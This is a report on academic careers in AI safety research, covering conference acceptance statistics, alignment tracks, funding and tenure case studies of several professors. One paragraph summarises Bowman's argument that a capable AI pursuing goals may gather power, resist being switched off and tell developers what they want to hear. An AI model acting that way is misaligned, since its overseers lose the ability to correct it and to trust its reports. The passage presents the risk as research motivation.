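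By 2025 the social-impact field had several venues, including a special track at AAAI, a large general AI conference. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI for Social Impact* explains that high-quality work in these areas often produces papers unlike traditional submissions. Yet the researchers Majumdar and colleagues interviewed still complained about pressure to publish. One said that a PhD student's peers might write three papers a year while the student spends months on engineering with no clear route to a paper. The interviewees were recruited because they had published in these venues, so the sample leaves out people who gave up. Safety researchers seldom have to deploy a system with a charity or a hospital, so they should feel less of this pressure, but a dedicated track wouldn't do much to relieve it.

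### How many safety papers get in

The most thorough count comes from Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which argues that safety research neglects harm to Black people. Silva collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, and had language models sort them by title and abstract. A second model agreed with 98% of the first-stage decisions about which papers to keep. The definition of safety is fairly narrow, covering the alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems but not general work on making models more reliable. The ICLR figures in the table come from *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

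| Year | Safety papers accepted at ten conferences | Share of all accepted papers | ICLR submissions | ICLR acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 2,593 | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% | 4,955 | 31.7% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% | 7,401 | 30.5% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 11,663 | 31.7% |

The conferences accepted as many safety papers in 2023 as in the previous three years combined, and eight times the 2023 number in 2025. This growth rules out the strongest version of the 2022 fear, that reviewers won't accept safety work. It doesn't show that a safety paper now has good odds, because a topic's share of accepted papers can grow when more people submit papers on it.

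The acceptance rate for safety papers equals the overall rate multiplied by safety's share of accepted papers and divided by its share of submissions. Safety papers made up 6.4% of accepted papers across the ten conferences. If the same was true at ICLR in 2025, where the overall acceptance rate was 31.7%, the rate for safety papers depends heavily on their share of submissions, but the figure for that share is missing. The rate would be about 41% if they made up 5% of submissions, 31.7% if they made up 6.4%, and about 20% if they made up 10%. A lab submitting three papers would have a 21% chance of three rejections at the highest of these rates and about a 50% chance at the lowest.

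Some submission figures exist, but they don't match Silva's categories. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* lists 535 ICLR 2024 submissions under the subject area "Societal Considerations including Fairness, Safety, Privacy". That is about 7% of the year's submissions. The area mixes safety with topics that Silva counts as ethics, and researchers could submit interpretability papers under a different area.

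*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) grouped submissions to ICLR 2020 by their wording and compared acceptance rates across the groups. Papers on black-box adversarial attacks, which fool a model without access to its inner workings, had the highest rate, 53.33%, about twice the conference average. Papers on few-shot learning (teaching a model from a handful of examples) had the lowest, 10.53%. The groups were probably small, since 8 acceptances out of 15 would give 53.33%, and the result covers a single year. Still, adversarial attacks are a safety topic with a clear measure of success, which is how often the attack works. Their high acceptance rate in 2020, when very few papers called themselves safety research, fits the view that what matters is whether a paper has a clear test.

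#### Which topics get in

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers that Silva counted. Interpretability has 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 422, and alignment training has 398. Over six years, the conferences accepted only 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on control (limiting the damage that a model could do even if its goals were bad) and 1 on biological risk. Nearly 94% of all safety papers use automated metrics.

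These counts matter for a lab choosing how far to pivot. A language-processing group that moves to red-teaming joins a topic with hundreds of accepted papers, while a group that moves to hidden goals in AI agents has 14 to use as models. Silva gave each paper one main topic, so some related work may be counted under other headings.

Papers on scheming and control may be scarce for reasons other than rejection, since many people who work on these topics are at companies or nonprofits and don't need conference papers. Hobbhahn, who now runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for research on the newest models. In a 2023 post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave for not submitting: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know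 how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. A commenter objected that for some projects the time might really be better spent elsewhere. That can be true for a nonprofit, but an assistant professor needs the papers, and the lack of earlier ones at these conferences makes each new one harder to write and to review.

A similar pattern appears before the boom under a much broader definition of safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers in data, an old concern of ordinary machine learning, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that defining safety by existential risk may exclude researchers who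 work on safety for other reasons. Lab heads can also use the review as a list of safety topics that academics could publish on well before 2022.

#### Safety or ethics

A lab that moves into safety from research on discrimination or privacy faces another problem, because the safety and ethics communities rarely work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

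The communities also publish in different places. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language conferences, while about a third of ethics papers appeared at three specialist ethics conferences. A fairness researcher who turns to alignment will therefore often need different venues and reviewers, and later different people to write external letters. Silva's figures may slightly exaggerate the separation because the definitions classify most work on social bias as ethics.

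### Workshops and tracks since 2022

In late 2022 NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine-learning safety. The organisers' announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), describes it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who explained well how their work relates to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments. NeurIPS's *Morning Poster Session* (2022) confirms that the workshop was part of the official programme.

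The second prize paid people to explain how their work related to human extinction, which the academics Hobbhahn spoke to thought would damage their careers. The risk was low in practice, since an author could include the explanation in the workshop paper and cut it from the version later submitted to a main conference. The workshop also let newcomers meet people who already worked on safety, which mattered when there were so few of them.

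Later workshops covered narrower subjects. AIGOV, a workshop on governance, morality and law, ran at IJCAI in 2024 and at AAAI in 2025. *PSS 2025*, also at AAAI, invited papers on how people could live alongside a superintelligence they could not fully control, a topic most reviewers in 2022 would surely have found alarmist. Holliday (2024), in *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25*, invited work on social choice, the theory of how groups make decisions, and its use in AI safety and ethics. The workshop, held in Detroit in May 2025, accepted extended abstracts as well as full papers. Workshops like these suit a lab in its first year on a new subject because students can get comments on unfinished work.

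The more important change for careers came from AAAI, which announced a special track on AI alignment for its conference in early 2025. AAAI (2025) published the accepted papers as a separate 586-page issue of the proceedings, or roughly 70 papers at eight or nine pages each. The track continued at the January 2026 conference, and AAAI (2026) again published its papers in a separate volume. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* extended the track to the conference planned for February 2027, with full papers due by August 21, 2026 and decisions expected on November 30.

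The rules for the 2026 conference show how the track differs from ordinary review. AAAI (2025) told reviewers to judge four things:

- **Relevance.** The paper should address a problem central to developing safe AI systems that are aligned with human values.
- **Existing literature.** It should discuss earlier approaches from within alignment research.
- **Novelty.** It can offer a new method, or a new perspective or analysis.
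- **Evaluation.** The tests should be good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment.

The third criterion would help the hypothetical lab's concealment study, because an analysis can count as new without a new algorithm. The fourth still leaves reviewers to decide whether 40 scenarios the lab made itself are enough. The topic list includes oversight, control and superintelligence, so reviewers can't easily call those subjects out of scope. The second criterion is harder for newcomers, who have to learn the alignment literature before they submit.

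Authors also have to choose between the alignment track and the main track before submitting, because AAAI does not transfer papers between them. A paper that the alignment reviewers reject has to wait for another conference. AAAI says it received nearly 29,000 main-track submissions for 2026 and reviewed about 23,000 of them, nearly twice as many as the year before. For 2025, the main track accepted very roughly a quarter of the papers it reviewed, if Silva's count of 3,182 accepted AAAI papers is a fair guide. Without the same figures for the alignment track, an author can't tell which track is easier to get into.

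Two other outlets are useful for safety labs. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that began in 2023, reviews full papers and suits labs that study attacks and defences. Roytburg and Miller group it with the specialist ethics and safety conferences. Transactions on Machine Learning Research, a general journal that opened in 2022, asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. It puts less weight on novelty, so a careful measurement paper has a better chance there.

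### Which papers a tenure committee would count

University guidelines seldom mention safety venues by name, so the weights in this table are inferences from how committees usually treat conferences and workshops:

| Outlet | Review | Likely weight in a tenure case |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR main conferences | Full | Highest, whatever the topic |
| AAAI alignment track | Full, on AAAI's usual schedule | Close to an ordinary AAAI paper |
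| SaTML | Full | Depends on whether the letter writers know it |
| Transactions on Machine Learning Research | Full | Good in departments that value journals, less certain elsewhere |
| Safety workshops | Light | Low, though useful for contacts |

Committees already know AAAI, so a professor with a paper in its alignment track doesn't have to explain the venue, while a SaTML paper may need a sentence of explanation in the external letters. Many machine-learning specialists rate AAAI a little below the three largest conferences, so an assistant professor in a strong department would probably still want several papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Judging by Silva's count, this seems realistic in interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. In control or scheming, several papers would be a noticeable fraction of all those the three conferences have ever accepted on the topic.

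Preprints do little to change this. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's biggest papers on Twitter before it begins. A widely read preprint can persuade a letter writer that the work matters, but a committee of people from other departments will still look for the accepted version. Acceptance is harder to get when a paper is far from its author's earlier work.

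### The complaint about interpretability newcomers

Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences, and some reviewers there are unhappy with how newcomers behave. Researchers in natural language processing had studied how language models work internally for years before safety funders took an interest. Transformer reports their complaint that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact computations inside a network, "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

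Hobbhahn had conceded something similar in a 2022 post. Academics had pointed out work on interpretability and robustness that Hobbhahn didn't know about, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that safety researchers sometimes repeat existing work. This is partly because of their training. Someone who learned the subject from forum posts and a short fellowship knows the recent safety work but may never have read the conference papers from five years earlier.

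The demand for supervision has also drawn in established academics. In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observe, half in jest, that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." So the critics and the newcomers now overlap. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects for a different reason. He calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, a professor who moves a lab into the field because it is fashionable could lose funding and students before their tenure case is ready.

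For a paper under review, the complaint that it ignores earlier work is the easier one to address. A reviewer from language processing who finds an old method presented as new has a good reason to recommend rejection, whatever they think of safety. The hypothetical lab, which used to work on language processing, would already know the older papers and many of the people who wrote them. A lab that comes to interpretability from computer vision or robotics would need some months of reading first, or a co-author who has already done it.

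## Turning a lab after tenure: Samuel Bowman at New York University

Samuel Bowman ran a language-processing lab at New York University (NYU), much like the invented lab, and started a group devoted to alignment in the year he got tenure. Tenure secured his professorship, but the group was less secure because it depended on him, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, hired him. Most of the evidence comes from pages that Bowman and NYU wrote about their own work, which are good on dates and plans but unlikely to mention what went badly.

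### From benchmarks to alignment

Bowman became known for building datasets. As a PhD student at Stanford, he led the collection of about 500,000 pairs of sentences, which researchers used to test whether a model can tell that one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. At NYU he helped build a more varied version. Reviewers in language processing know how to judge such work, and most of the record that NYU assessed for tenure must have been similar.

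| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Bowman joins NYU |
| 2021 | He wins an NSF CAREER award |
| Summer 2022 | His research leave begins |
| Autumn 2022 | His tenure takes effect |
| October 2022 | He announces the NYU Alignment Research Group |
| 2024 | He stops leading the group, by his own account |
| July 2026 | The group joins a Microsoft research alliance |

Bowman received the CAREER award in 2021, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman*. NYU Courant announced his tenure and a sabbatical year at Anthropic in the same brief notice, *Sam Bowman Promoted to Associate Professor*.

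Bowman was interested in safety before he got tenure. In *Samuel Bowman*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his years as an assistant professor, he wrote that people would probably keep using machine learning in higher-stakes settings without conclusive evidence that it was robust, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents. He also published a paper warning language researchers against understating what their models could do. NYU still gave him tenure, but his letter writers could discuss the well-known datasets he had produced over the years.

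### What the group set out to do

Bowman explained his reasons in a founding post on NYU's site. Models had solved most of the benchmarks that researchers found credible in 2018 or 2019, and had gained abilities that nobody designed. He thought another decade or so of this progress could plausibly produce human-like behaviour in most language use, reasoning and planning. In his view, the danger has only two firm requirements, that the systems be competent enough and that they be too opaque for anyone to audit their reasoning reliably. He argued that a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has reason to gather power and to stop people switching it off. Training it to be truthful may not help, because a model that understands its situation might learn to tell its developers what they already believe.

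Bowman chose alignment because many of its open problems looked like research in language processing. This made the change fairly small, since his students could keep running experiments on language models.

The group was also a smaller commitment than its name suggests. Bowman wrote that university labs are mostly labels for clusters of people in existing departments. He meant this one as a signal that he and about a dozen researchers who had signed up would choose projects that address these risks, though he noted that not all of them would endorse everything in the post. His older NYU groups continued, so a student who didn't want to work on alignment could presumably keep working on another topic.

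Potts, one of Bowman's former PhD advisers, objected to the label "alignment" when he interviewed Bowman in *Podcast episode* (2023). Bowman described alignment as the part of building a model in which developers communicate what they want, after earlier training has taught the model about the world. By that definition, adapting an ordinary language model to classify sentences is alignment work. Potts called this "a weird and confusing branding for something we all do", and thought that using the word presupposed an answer to the question of whose wishes a system should follow. Bowman replied that the concept is most useful for future systems that know how to do a task and still don't do it, and that researchers can work on steering a model while others work on who should steer it. An assistant professor could face Potts's objection in an external tenure letter and have no chance to reply.

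Bowman blamed some of the resistance on poor advocacy. He wrote in *Sam Bowman*, a collection of his forum comments, that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the basic arguments.

### Two failures and a success

The group's clearest line of published work tested debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent can attack it. Bowman and his colleagues used people in place of the AI systems. The debaters had read a long passage, and the judge had to answer a hard question about it without reading it. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading benchmark his lab had built before he got tenure.

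In the team's first two debate experiments, judges did no better after reading one argument from each side, and adding a round of counterarguments didn't help. The second result appeared at the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop. Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate and said the team would look for other settings. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the team allowed longer exchanges, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

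The success came more than a year after the first failure. That delay would have set back an untenured professor's career, but Bowman had tenure and could wait.

He also helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a $250,000 prize pool for finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Bowman considered it a long shot. The organisers awarded several third prizes but judged no entry important enough for first prize.

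### Who paid

Bowman's CAREER award supported data collection. For alignment work he turned to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which included him in a $15.7 million round of alignment grants. Open Philanthropy named 23 recipients, so the average grant was at most about $680,000, enough to run the invented lab for about 15 months. Bowman's NYU colleague He He won a grant in the same round. Open Philanthropy also gave $40,000 over three years for an alignment dataset Bowman was developing, which would pay for one of the invented lab's students for about five months.

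Bowman wrote in his forum comments that neither talent nor outside support was holding the lab back at the time, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. He didn't name the bottleneck, but supervision is the obvious candidate, since he was spending the year at Anthropic.

### Does tenure usually change what people study?

Defenders of tenure argue that job security lets professors take risks like Bowman's. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, using seven data sources on 12,611 American faculty in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. The study tracked their work from five years before tenure to five years after. To identify each person's topics, the researchers linked papers that shared references and used an algorithm to group them into clusters. A cluster that appeared only after tenure counted as a new topic.

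About two-thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about one-third dropped at least one old topic. Almost nobody switched completely. Bowman fits this pattern, because he added an alignment group and kept working on language models and their evaluation. But he had spoken publicly about catastrophic risk and started the debate experiments before his tenure took effect, so tenure seems to have let him expand a move he had already begun.

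Tripodi and colleagues also counted hits, using nearly the same definition as Hill and colleagues. The share and number of hits generally fell after tenure, and researchers tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure. Later papers combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but the change was gradual, with no jump in the tenure year.

The most useful comparison for a lab head covers the roughly 5,000 people who started a new topic after tenure. Their papers on the new topic became hits more often than their later papers on the old topic, but less often than their pre-tenure papers on the old topic. Output on old topics declined after tenure in every discipline, but in laboratory fields, papers on new topics kept total output close to its peak.

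This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, though Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang worked on both studies. Hill and colleagues measured distance from earlier work, while Tripodi and colleagues compared a new topic with an old one that may have been running out of good questions. Tripodi and colleagues could also study only people who had published on their new topic, so their results leave out attempts that produced no papers. A tenured professor therefore can't conclude that pivoting helps on average, but staying put has drawbacks too.

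The evidence that tenure itself causes the change is limited. The researchers compared the faculty with graduates of similar doctoral programmes who did not get tenure during the study, who moved to Europe or who joined American government labs. None of these groups showed the same sharp change in publication rates, which links the publishing pattern to tenure, but the researchers found only a correlation between tenure and new topics. The main sample includes only faculty who published at least once after tenure, so it omits anyone who left for a company and stopped publishing.

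### What tenure did not protect

NYU announced that Bowman would take a sabbatical in the 2022–23 academic year. He later described an extended leave "through at least 2025", during which he mostly led a research group at Anthropic. In July 2026 NYU still listed him as an associate professor. Tenure let him try a company job for a year, stay for several more and keep the option of returning. An assistant professor who did the same might use up much of the tenure clock, unless the university agreed to stop it.

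His students and colleagues had no such protection. Bowman had warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the first year and that he wanted people who could work fairly independently. The NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* shows that in 2023 he tried to fill the gap by hiring someone with mentoring experience and four years of research to lead or oversee projects with more junior students and staff. This person would do much of a principal investigator's supervising without a permanent post. The job paid at least $90,000 a year on a renewable one-year term. With benefits at Alabama's rate, that comes to about $114,000, close to the invented lab's postdoc budget.

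Bowman continued to advise research at NYU but stopped accepting new students. This approach lets a lab wind down without abandoning its current students. If the invented lab's four students were spread evenly over a 5.7-year doctorate and none were replaced, about three would have finished after four years. The last student would have little company and a supervisor who worked elsewhere.

A loss for the university isn't necessarily a loss for safety research. Bowman's recruitment notice offered "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day" (specialised chips for training models) and some cloud computing, which is generous for a university but far less than an AI company has. His founding post also encouraged readers to apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. But a student chooses an adviser for five or six years, and a company can hire that adviser at any point. Prospective students may want to ask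 who else in the department could supervise the same project.

Some academics divide their time instead of taking a long leave. Pavel Izmailov is an assistant professor at NYU and a scientist at Anthropic, according to a group page at NYU Courant. This keeps the supervisor in the department, but students share their supervisor's time with a higher-paying employer.

### The group under He He and Mengye Ren

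The Alignment Research Group continued after its founder's involvement ended. In July 2026 Microsoft admitted it to the External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities that works with the company's own red team on AI safety and security. NYU Courant's *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft’s External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA)* (2026) reports that the group also received an unrestricted gift of $25,000. That would fund one student in the invented lab for just over three months, so the contacts and recognition are probably worth more than the money.

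NYU's announcement names Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as the three leaders. But Bowman dates his leadership to 2022–24, and in the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* he uses the phrase "When I was active at NYU". The university probably reused an old description, and Bowman is the better authority on when he stopped.

The group likely survived because it already had other professors to run it, whereas a lab with a single principal investigator would have had nobody to take over. One of them, He He, had separate alignment funding and had co-supervised a postdoc with Bowman, Shi Feng, who is now an assistant professor at George Washington University.

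NYU describes He He and Ren as assistant professors. If those titles are current, a group that Bowman started once his own job was secure now depends on two people who still have to pass a tenure review, in which its papers will count for or against them. The titles could be as out of date as the description of Bowman, in which case the group is more secure.

### Yoshua Bengio's turn in 2023

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had far more standing when he turned to safety. He had held a university post since the 1990s and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for work on neural networks. After the release of ChatGPT, he said publicly that he worried about losing control of advanced AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he later chaired an international scientific report on AI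 safety for governments. Tripodi and colleagues note earlier findings that winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal often move into topics they know less well, so a change of direction like Bengio's is less unusual at that level than for a newly tenured professor.

Bengio also had options that Bowman lacked. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, with about $30 million, enough to fund the invented lab for more than 50 years. Few professors could raise that much for a new direction. Like Bowman, he moved much of his effort outside the university, and he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had founded. Mila had well over a hundred affiliated professors to carry on its work.

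## Working on safety before tenure: Cambridge, Berkeley, MIT and the postdoc years

Bowman and Bengio had secure jobs by the time they made safety their main subject. David Krueger, Jacob Steinhardt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell ran safety labs as assistant professors, but all three already worked on safety when they were hired, so their departments knew what to expect. Their careers are decent evidence on whether a safety record can pass review, but poor evidence on how much an assistant professor risks by switching to safety.

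| | Krueger | Steinhardt | Hadfield-Menell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First faculty post | Cambridge, 2021 | Berkeley, 2019 | MIT, 2021 |
| Present rank | Assistant professor, Montreal | Associate professor, Berkeley | Associate professor without tenure, MIT |
| Tenure | No documented decision | Comes with the rank under university rules | No documented decision |
| Second role | Heads the nonprofit Evitable | Heads the nonprofit Transluce | Research chief at a safety company until 2024 |

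### Krueger at Cambridge and Montreal

Krueger trained in deep learning in Montreal, partly under Bengio, and interned on DeepMind's safety team in 2018. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a profile from his Cambridge years, he wrote openly that he got into AI because he worried about its effects on society, especially existential risk. He went further in an interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. He doubted that anyone could solve alignment to the standard that existential safety demands, and he wanted academics to help build support for not developing some AI systems.

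Cambridge hired Krueger in 2021, about a year before Hobbhahn's conversations with wary PhD students. He looked for talented people who understood both machine learning and the safety problem, and let his seven PhD students lead their own projects. By reputation, most of them had come to Cambridge to work on safety with him. A lab that has just switched to safety lacks this advantage because its students joined to work on something else.

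Safety donors paid for much of this. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* records a $200,000 grant for computing in February 2021, when the group had fewer than two graphics chips per member and none of the best ones. Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is $62,500 a year, or about two-thirds of the annual cost of one student in the invented lab. Krueger also received money from the same round of alignment grants as Bowman.

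Krueger left for the University of Montreal in 2024, after helping to found the British government's AI safety institute as a research director. Mila, Bengio's old institute, announced in *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* that he had won a chair under Canada's national AI strategy, which gives professors stable research funding. The announcement lists human extinction among the risks his work addresses. He also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy set up by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* describes a project on "semantic test set contamination", a problem that could make tests of language models misleading. Reviewers with no interest in extinction could still see the value of that project.

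None of this was a tenure decision. Krueger left Cambridge after about three years, when a British lecturer may still be on probation, so his move is weak evidence of whether Cambridge would have kept him. He is still an assistant professor in Montreal, but is on leave for 2026 and not taking new students. He runs Evitable, which he founded in 2025 to organise public opposition to the race to build superintelligence.

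### Steinhardt at Berkeley

Steinhardt has the strongest claim to have passed a tenure review on a safety record. He was an assistant professor when he won a Schmidt Sciences fellowship in 2023. By April 2025 he was an associate professor in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. Every appointment at that rank carries tenure under the University of California's *General University Policy Regarding Academic Appointees* (2025), so his title implies that he has it.

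The University of California also limits assistant professors to eight years of service without a promotion, under its *Limitation on Total Period of Service with Certain Academic Titles* (2018). Steinhardt started in 2019 and was promoted at least two years before reaching that limit.

By the time of his review, Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into practical research questions. He had also designed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls the most common benchmark for measuring AI capabilities. People with no interest in safety use and cite MMLU, as they do Bowman's datasets. A committee that thought alignment was a strange topic could still see that the field depended on his work. An assistant professor whose only output was a set of home-made scenarios for catching deceptive agents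 would have a harder time persuading that committee.

Steinhardt's main appointment was also in a statistics department. Safety professors work in several kinds of department, and the department affects who writes their tenure letters. A statistician may care less than a machine-learning researcher about whether a paper beats the best benchmark score, and more about whether its measurements are sound.

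He got funding almost as soon as he started. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years to pay students working on robustness, learning human values and combining people's preferences, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. That comes to about $370,000 a year, which would cover all four of the invented lab's PhD students. More support followed in March 2022. In May 2025, the lab got $2,587,634 over three years for computing alone, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. That is nearly eleven times the invented lab's computing budget. Open Philanthropy separately gave $100,000 toward running the lab.

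So one donor repeatedly supported the lab while its head was working toward tenure. He may well have had federal grants too, but he could afford to lose one. An assistant professor who switches in year three has to find such a donor before having any safety papers to show, and would be unwise to count on several renewals from the same one.

In October 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds public tools for inspecting AI systems, and he is its chief executive. SCAI's biography doesn't date his promotion, so the launch may have come shortly before or after it. Like Bowman when he went to Anthropic, Steinhardt took on a second organisation without resigning his university post.

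### Hadfield-Menell's first promotion at MIT

MIT has an extra step between assistant professor and tenure, the rank of associate professor without tenure. Its electrical engineering and computer science department (EECS) promoted Hadfield-Menell and six others to that rank on July 1, 2025, according to *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments*. The promotion means the department thinks the person is on course for tenure, but the decisive vote comes later.

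Hadfield-Menell was promoted at a normal speed, after about four years. That notice and MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* give arrival dates for eight others who got the same promotion, in fields such as microscopy, algorithms and photonic chips. They waited between four and five and a half years. These dates give no sign that working on alignment slowed him down, but the lists leave out people who left before promotion, and there may have been a lot of disagreement over his case that the timing doesn't show.

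The 2025 notice explicitly describes his subject as "agent alignment", and mentions his seminar on alignment, his advice to policymakers and his years as research chief of a company selling AI safety services. It also lists plenty of conventional service, including courses in introductory programming and robotics, which gave any colleagues who doubted the research other reasons to want him around.

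MIT may not have decided Hadfield-Menell's tenure case yet. He is not among the four people MIT EECS gave tenure from July 2026, or the ten people across the School of Engineering listed in MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026*. But Jacob Andreas, a language researcher on both lists, joined in 2019 and so waited seven years. At that pace, Hadfield-Menell's turn would come in about 2028. Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* calls him an associate professor and doesn't mention tenure, which is consistent with an undecided case.

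His known safety grants include one from the same Open Philanthropy round as Krueger's and a 2022 Schmidt Sciences fellowship. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* adds $30,000 over three years for his group, through a nonprofit that supports university researchers. That $10,000 a year helps with small purchases and travel but can't replace a research grant.

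### The assistant professors who are hard to find

The most informative case would be someone hired for another topic who turned the lab to safety in year two or three and then came up for tenure. Nobody in the table did that. The closest public evidence is the list of recipients in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which includes professors at Texas, Illinois, Chicago, North Carolina and Massachusetts. Many of them were already known for work in language processing or general machine learning. The grants let them add an alignment project to a lab that was already running, a small change they could easily reverse.

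Daniel Kang is a clearer example of a change in direction. Kang built database systems for machine learning as a doctoral student at Stanford, but soon after starting at Illinois in 2023 became known for testing whether language-model agents could hack websites and exploit software flaws. Kang made the change at the start of the tenure clock, with fewer unfinished projects to drop, and the new work had an obvious measure of success. A tenure decision would normally come near the end of the decade.

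Failures are much harder to trace. Universities don't announce tenure denials, and an assistant professor who expects a bad vote often leaves before it. A lab that tries safety for two years and goes back to its old topic just stops publishing on safety.

Suppose 20 assistant professors redirect their labs toward safety. Eight get tenure, six leave for companies before the vote, four return to their old topics and two are denied tenure. Someone who later searches for tenured safety professors finds the eight and might conclude that the move is fairly safe, though only 40% of the original group got tenure as safety researchers. The six who left are hard to classify, because some would have got tenure but preferred to work at a company.

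Of the three people in the table, only Steinhardt has reached the tenure decision. Even if half of all such cases failed, any one case would have an even chance of succeeding. All three were also strong enough to be hired by Cambridge, Berkeley or MIT, so their odds were probably better than most people's from the start.

### Krueger's case for academia

In a 2021 post called *AI x-risk reduction*, written before he started at Cambridge, Krueger explained why he was taking the job. Many people in the field thought industry was the better choice, since companies had more resources and would probably build the systems that mattered. Krueger accepted both points but thought an academic could do more by training new researchers. He roughly estimated that a professor could produce about ten in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry.

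He also wanted independence and disliked having a boss. He didn't like coding much and had more ideas than he could pursue alone. He thought a faculty title would carry more weight than a company one when he spoke in public, and that many academics suspected company researchers of selling out. He also thought companies would not back regulation that threatened their business. Tenure offered better job security than a technology company.

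That last advantage comes at the end of the process. Until then, an assistant professor has to keep senior people in the field content, which is a reason to be careful about advocacy. The British post Krueger took doesn't lead to American-style tenure, but his public campaigning suggests that this did not hold him back. He had colleagues at both Mila and Cambridge who were sympathetic to the subject, though, and someone alone in a sceptical department may feel less free.

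One commenter on the post objected that getting a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is far harder than getting a research job in industry. Another replied that a candidate can try for the faculty job first and, if that fails, take a research job after perhaps two more years as a postdoc. A third worried that high-impact work in language processing increasingly needed the largest models, so a professor in that field might do little useful research directly and have an influence only through students who went to companies. Krueger suggested working with companies, lobbying for public money and studying smaller versions of the problem.

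The "exponential growth" he hoped for from mentoring also looks slow given the hiring figures. If safety students are typical of American computing PhDs, about one in ten becomes a professor straight after graduating, and a few more do so after a postdoc. A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes the median 5.7 years finishes in 2033. If that person then does a two-year postdoc and gets a faculty job, their own first student would graduate in about 2041.

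### Is a six-year clock too long?

Krueger said his argument depended mainly on timelines, meaning how soon very advanced AI arrives. He thought academia was clearly better if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was more than five to ten years away. For someone deciding whether to start a PhD, he agreed that the figure was more like 10 to 15. He was also pessimistic about humanity's chances if timelines were short, so he thought it reasonable to aim at longer ones, where he expected to have more influence.

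In 2022, one critic drew the opposite conclusion from that last point. If the safety field keeps growing, nearly a thousand times as much safety work might be done before advanced AI arrives if that takes 20 years rather than five, so one more person would matter far less. After making some allowance for success being easier to reach with more time, the critic divided the value of work by about ten for each decade of delay. Another participant thought a factor of three to five was more likely.

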